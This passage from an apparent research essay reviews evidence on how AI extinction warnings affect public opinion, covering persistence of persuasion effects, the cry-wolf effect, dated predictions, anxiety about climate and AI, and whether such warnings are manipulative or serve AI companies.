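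Yang and colleagues recommend starting with narrow technical subjects where governments have the same needs. Xiao also favors small steps, such as joint exercises, shared definitions and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xiao's main reason is that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and two governments that distrust each other might have very little time to find out which it was. Neither government has to give up its lead to reduce that danger. Trump could therefore insist on winning the AI race in mid-September and, less than two weeks later, agree with Xi to set up the incident channel.

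## Do repeated warnings lose their effect, and what harm can they do?

Most experiments on AI warnings measure opinions within minutes of a single message. A campaign needs any change in opinion to last until people vote or a legislature acts, despite whatever else people hear in the meantime.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) combined 18 experiments on subjects from gun control to global warming. Participants answered the same questions again about ten days after reading or watching a message. On average, 44 per cent of the initial effect remained, and large effects lasted no better than small ones.

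The kind of message mattered more. Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. Suppose someone's support for a pause on AI depends on two of them:

support = 0.5 × (how dangerous AI seems) + 0.2 × (how far they trust regulators)

A reminder of the danger might raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. If the weight has fallen to 0.6 ten days later, a third of the effect is left. A new argument, such as an explanation of how testing works, adds a third term to the sum. If its weight starts at 0.3 and settles at 0.2, two-thirds of the effect is left. Coppock made up these weights as an illustration, but the experiments followed the same pattern.

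| Predicted durability | Typical message | Effect left after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A reminder or cue, such as which party backs a policy | 18% |
| Moderate | A mixture of reminder and information | 34% |
| Strong | New facts or a detailed argument | 58% |

Coppock registered the predictions in advance for only ten of the experiments, and most participants came from one online marketplace, so the exact percentages may not carry over to AI. Telling people what economists agree on kept only 15 per cent of its effect, perhaps because it mainly showed them which answer counted as correct. A bare statement that experts fear extinction, like the one in 2023, could lose its effect as quickly.

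Newspaper opinion pieces kept much more of their effect, 52 per cent after ten days and 50 per cent after thirty. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points that were still visible after at least a month.

This makes the disappointing two-month follow-up by Battiston and colleagues less decisive than it looked. Suppose half of their pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect, about 3.4 points, had remained. With 2,991 people in four groups of similar size, the gap between two groups can vary by about five points by chance, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small.

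### Hearing the other side, and hearing it again

Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning also hear from others who say it is wrong. Ethan Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Wood studied this for climate change. According to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, reading about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate, but opinion articles that cast doubt on the science "all but eliminated" the gains. GW Today's *Study* quotes Porter calling the gains "fleeting", and reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after reading the sceptical articles.

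The evidence on AI points the same way, although nobody designed it as a test of competing messages. In the AI Impacts poll, listing objections under the arguments reversed the arguments' effect, and a reminder about China cut support for limits on AI development by 16 points. A campaigner who raises the alarm will therefore probably lose some of the support gained as soon as a politician calls the danger a hoax.

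Repetition could make up for some of this loss, or it could wear people out. In *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023), Christofer Skurka, Jessica Myrick and Yin Yang showed people threatening climate news several days in a row. Fear did not fade over three days. In a second, seven-day experiment, fear and intentions to act rose, then levelled off at around six exposures. How important people personally considered the issue and how confident they were in their own ability to do something about it both kept rising all week.

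That confidence rose, whereas people who believe that alarm breeds fatalism would have expected it to fall. But the effects were small, and the trends were the same whether the articles were very threatening or only mildly so. The rise may therefore come from reading about the climate or answering the same questions every day, rather than from fear. A week is also short compared with the three and a half years since the extinction statement.

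Coppock's distinction suggests how repeated AI warnings could weaken even if nobody gets tired of them. The idea that AI could end humanity was new information for many people in 2023. Someone who has heard it dozens of times gets only a reminder, and the effect of a reminder fades faster. Campaigners could avoid this by adding new information each time, such as a recent incident or an explanation of a specific law.

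### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

When people respond less to warnings after false alarms, psychologists call it the "cry wolf" effect. Weather forecasters have good reason to study it, since around three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice, some of them with advice from a decision aid. People trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often when 38 of the aid's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68 per cent) than when 29 of 45 were (64 per cent). The effect was moderate, and the more cautious aid also gave two more correct warnings (18 against 16).

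Studies of real tornadoes have produced conflicting results. Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. They found that a high recent ratio in an area significantly increases deaths and injuries, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern states and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter.

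Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they do, which may be too favourable. But the residents in the survey had little idea of their county's real false-alarm ratio and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. A ratio that people don't notice seems unlikely to change their behaviour. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous, which would link false alarms to deaths even if everyone took every warning seriously. I think the cry-wolf effect is real but modest, and easier to produce in a laboratory than in a town.

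The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time. It advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and build trust in both the message and its source.

### Dated predictions

Climate campaigners have often set deadlines. In March 2009 Prince Charles said the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before risking catastrophic climate change, a period that ended in July 2017. In 2018 headline writers turned a scientific report about the emission cuts needed by 2030 into a warning that there were "twelve years" to save the planet.

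These were deadlines for action, so nothing visible happens when one passes. A sceptic can then conclude that the warning was false, and a believer that it is too late to act. Neither reaction helps a campaign, but the damage does not seem to have been widespread, since average belief in climate change was still very high in the 63-country study of 2022 and 2023. However, that average doesn't measure how many people stopped listening to the campaigners while still believing in the problem.

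Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults in March 2024 to read that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a comparison group that saw no date. Reading any of the forecasts made people a little more worried about unemployment but did not change their support for a universal income, job retraining or limits on automation.

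According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but they did not measure credibility, and the forecasts were about jobs rather than extinction. Still, people may find a warning with an early date less credible even before it can be proven wrong.

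How much credibility a warning should lose when nothing happens depends on what it claimed. Suppose someone is undecided, giving a 50 per cent chance that a forecaster is right and a 50 per cent chance that there is no danger at all. The forecaster says that AI has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Five quiet years have a probability of 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, if the forecaster is right, and 100 per cent if there is no danger. By Bayes' rule, the undecided person should now believe the forecaster with probability:

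0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 1) = 37 per cent

Trust falls from 50 to 37 per cent, a real but limited loss. It would fall only to about 47 per cent if the forecaster had put the risk at 2 per cent a year. It should fall to zero if the forecaster had said that catastrophe was certain within five years.

Few people do this arithmetic, and a newspaper may report "10 per cent a year" as "doom by 2031". Some readers will treat the year in the title of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race with China, as a prediction, whatever the text says. A campaigner who gives a probability and a range of dates loses less credibility when the first date passes, though the warning will probably get fewer headlines.

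### Anxiety about the climate and about AI

Even a warning that persuades people can hurt them. Psychologists have studied this harm most in relation to climate change, but they don't agree on what "climate anxiety" is. Von Gal and colleagues cite a review that found more than ten ways to measure it. They describe a continuum from mild worry, which can help people prepare for a real threat, to symptoms severe enough to disrupt their thinking and daily life. One common questionnaire has eight items on thoughts and emotions and five on everyday functioning.

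In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. People tend to agree with gloomy statements in surveys, and heatwaves or disappointment with governments, rather than campaigners' warnings, could have caused these feelings. Even so, the belief that humanity is doomed seems unlikely to be rare among young people.

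Experiments can't easily show whether frightening messages make vulnerable people ill, partly because researchers exclude such people to protect them. Von Gal and colleagues excluded volunteers who had had a psychiatric disorder in the previous five years or were taking psychiatric medication, so their finding that alarm increases motivation comes only from people in relatively good mental health.

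The evidence of distress about AI is more recent and more limited. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that therapists are hearing more about AI from their clients. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, even among clients outside the technology industry. Therapists in Silicon Valley probably see more of this distress than most, and a few interviews can't show how common it is.

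Two polls give a wider view:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026), April, 2,201 adults | Anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI | 53%, up from 44% in 2025 |
| Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), July, 1,690 adults | Anxious about the rise of AI | 61%, against 48% excited |

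Neither question mentioned extinction, and 72 per cent of Verasight's respondents expected fewer job opportunities, so much of the anxiety may be about work. The two figures in Verasight's poll add up to 109 per cent, so at least 9 per cent of people felt both anxious and excited. General anxiety also rose, with 48 per cent of the psychiatrists' sample saying they were more anxious than a year earlier, compared with 43 per cent in 2025. Both polls came before the loud warnings of September 2026, so they can't show their effect.

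Some of the gloom is older than the AI warnings. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) takes its title from something a friend of Torres, a political scientist, said in about 2017, years before ChatGPT. Torres calls this kind of feeling an "existential mood", which arises from the answers people take for granted to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could come soon and whether it is inevitable. A warning that persuades people that extinction is likely will do them more harm, and campaigners less good, if they also come to think it is inevitable.

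Von Gal and colleagues argue that people should not treat ordinary climate worry as an illness, because the threat is real. The same reasoning applies to worry about AI only if that danger is also real, which experts dispute. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see the anxious client as harmed by the warnings, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent will see a sensible reaction to bad news.

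### Is it wrong to frighten people who can't do anything?

On a common understanding, a message is manipulative when it gets around people's judgement, for example by hiding reasons for doubt or claiming more certainty than the speaker has. Critics say it is manipulative to frighten people who have no means to act, but frightening them is not enough to meet that definition. A doctor who tells a patient about an incurable disease is not manipulating them, because the patient may want to know and to plan.

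The comparison with a doctor's warning is limited because a patient chooses to see the doctor, who stays to answer questions, while a reader who sees an extinction warning on a phone, perhaps at age 13, did not ask for it. These differences are a reason to warn carefully and to say what can be done, which health research suggests is also more persuasive.

Voters can act on a warning by signing a petition, contacting a representative or supporting a candidate, though each person's influence is tiny. The criticism that warnings give the public no means to act is strongest against those that name no measure, such as the 2023 statement, and weakest against those that ask for a particular law.

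Defenders of such warnings answer that keeping quiet about a danger one sincerely believes in would be worse. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) adds the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100.

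Price argues that the burden of proof should therefore be uneven. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real heart attack can be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. If AI could kill eight billion people, those who want to dismiss the worry need far better evidence than those who want to investigate it. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But it isn't clear whether that limit would apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI.

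A simple inequality shows how far the principle reaches. A precaution is worth taking if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose L is eight billion lives, and a research programme whose cost is equivalent to 1,000 lives removes 1 per cent of the risk. The programme is worthwhile if p is above 1,000 ÷ (0.01 × 8 billion), or 1 in 80,000. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is far above that threshold.

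Suppose that a long pause also removes 1 per cent of the risk but delays medicines that would have saved ten million people. The pause is worthwhile only if p, the probability of catastrophe, is above 10 million ÷ (0.01 × 8 billion), or 12.5 per cent. At 5 per cent it would do more harm than good, unless we also count future generations. A low probability is enough to justify attention to the risk, which takes little effort, but a policy with serious drawbacks and an uncertain effect may require a higher one.

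Someone might object that the principle lets anyone demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who promises a vast harm or reward with only a minuscule chance of being real. Price accepts the worry as reasonable in general but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends on trusting the experts' estimates, which Price admits are imprecise and contested. Price argues that people managing a new risk have nothing better to use, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

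Price makes a good case that journals, governments and scientists should take the risk seriously, but a weaker one for frightening the public. Emergency room doctors test people with chest pain, but they do not tell everyone in the waiting room that they may be dying. Likewise, the *Challenger* engineers took their warning to the managers who could stop the launch. Price would answer that no institution yet has that authority over AI, so the responsibility falls on everyone who can influence the discussion.

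A lower bar for raising an alarm leads to more false alarms, which reduce some of the trust that a later warning will need. Price does not discuss this drawback. A speaker who follows the principle should say openly that the danger may well not happen, as a good forecaster does when warning of a tornado.

### Do extinction warnings help the companies?

In the 2023 editorial that Price criticises, *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The claims about investment and regulation are separate, and the evidence on them differs.

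Evidence from public opinion goes against the claim about regulation. In the Oxford experiment, all three articles about catastrophic risk raised support for a federal regulator, and large majorities of Americans wanted safety rules in 2026, after years of such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi did not find that extinction headlines made readers much less worried about present harms. But a company might gain from regulation if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't, so public support for rules doesn't prove that the warnings hurt the industry.

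The claim about investment is more plausible but untested. A firm that says its product could overpower humanity is also claiming that it is extremely capable, and investors may pay attention only to that claim. To test this, researchers would have to study investors rather than voters, for example by showing them the same company prospectus with and without an extinction warning. Among the public, far more people in the Politico poll thought the executives were sincere than called their warnings marketing.

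Whether a warning helps a company is also no evidence of whether it is true. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Such attacks do bear on the credibility of a chief executive who is raising money, but much less on that of university scientists without shares in the company or someone who gives up a job to speak.

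Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, offers a different explanation for such people. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared warning of extinction, Hamiel called the claim preposterous and blamed the atmosphere inside the AI companies. On this view the researcher is sincere but has absorbed colleagues' beliefs. That is possible, and it would apply equally to insiders who think the danger is exaggerated, since they too have spent years among colleagues who share their view and have more to lose by changing it.
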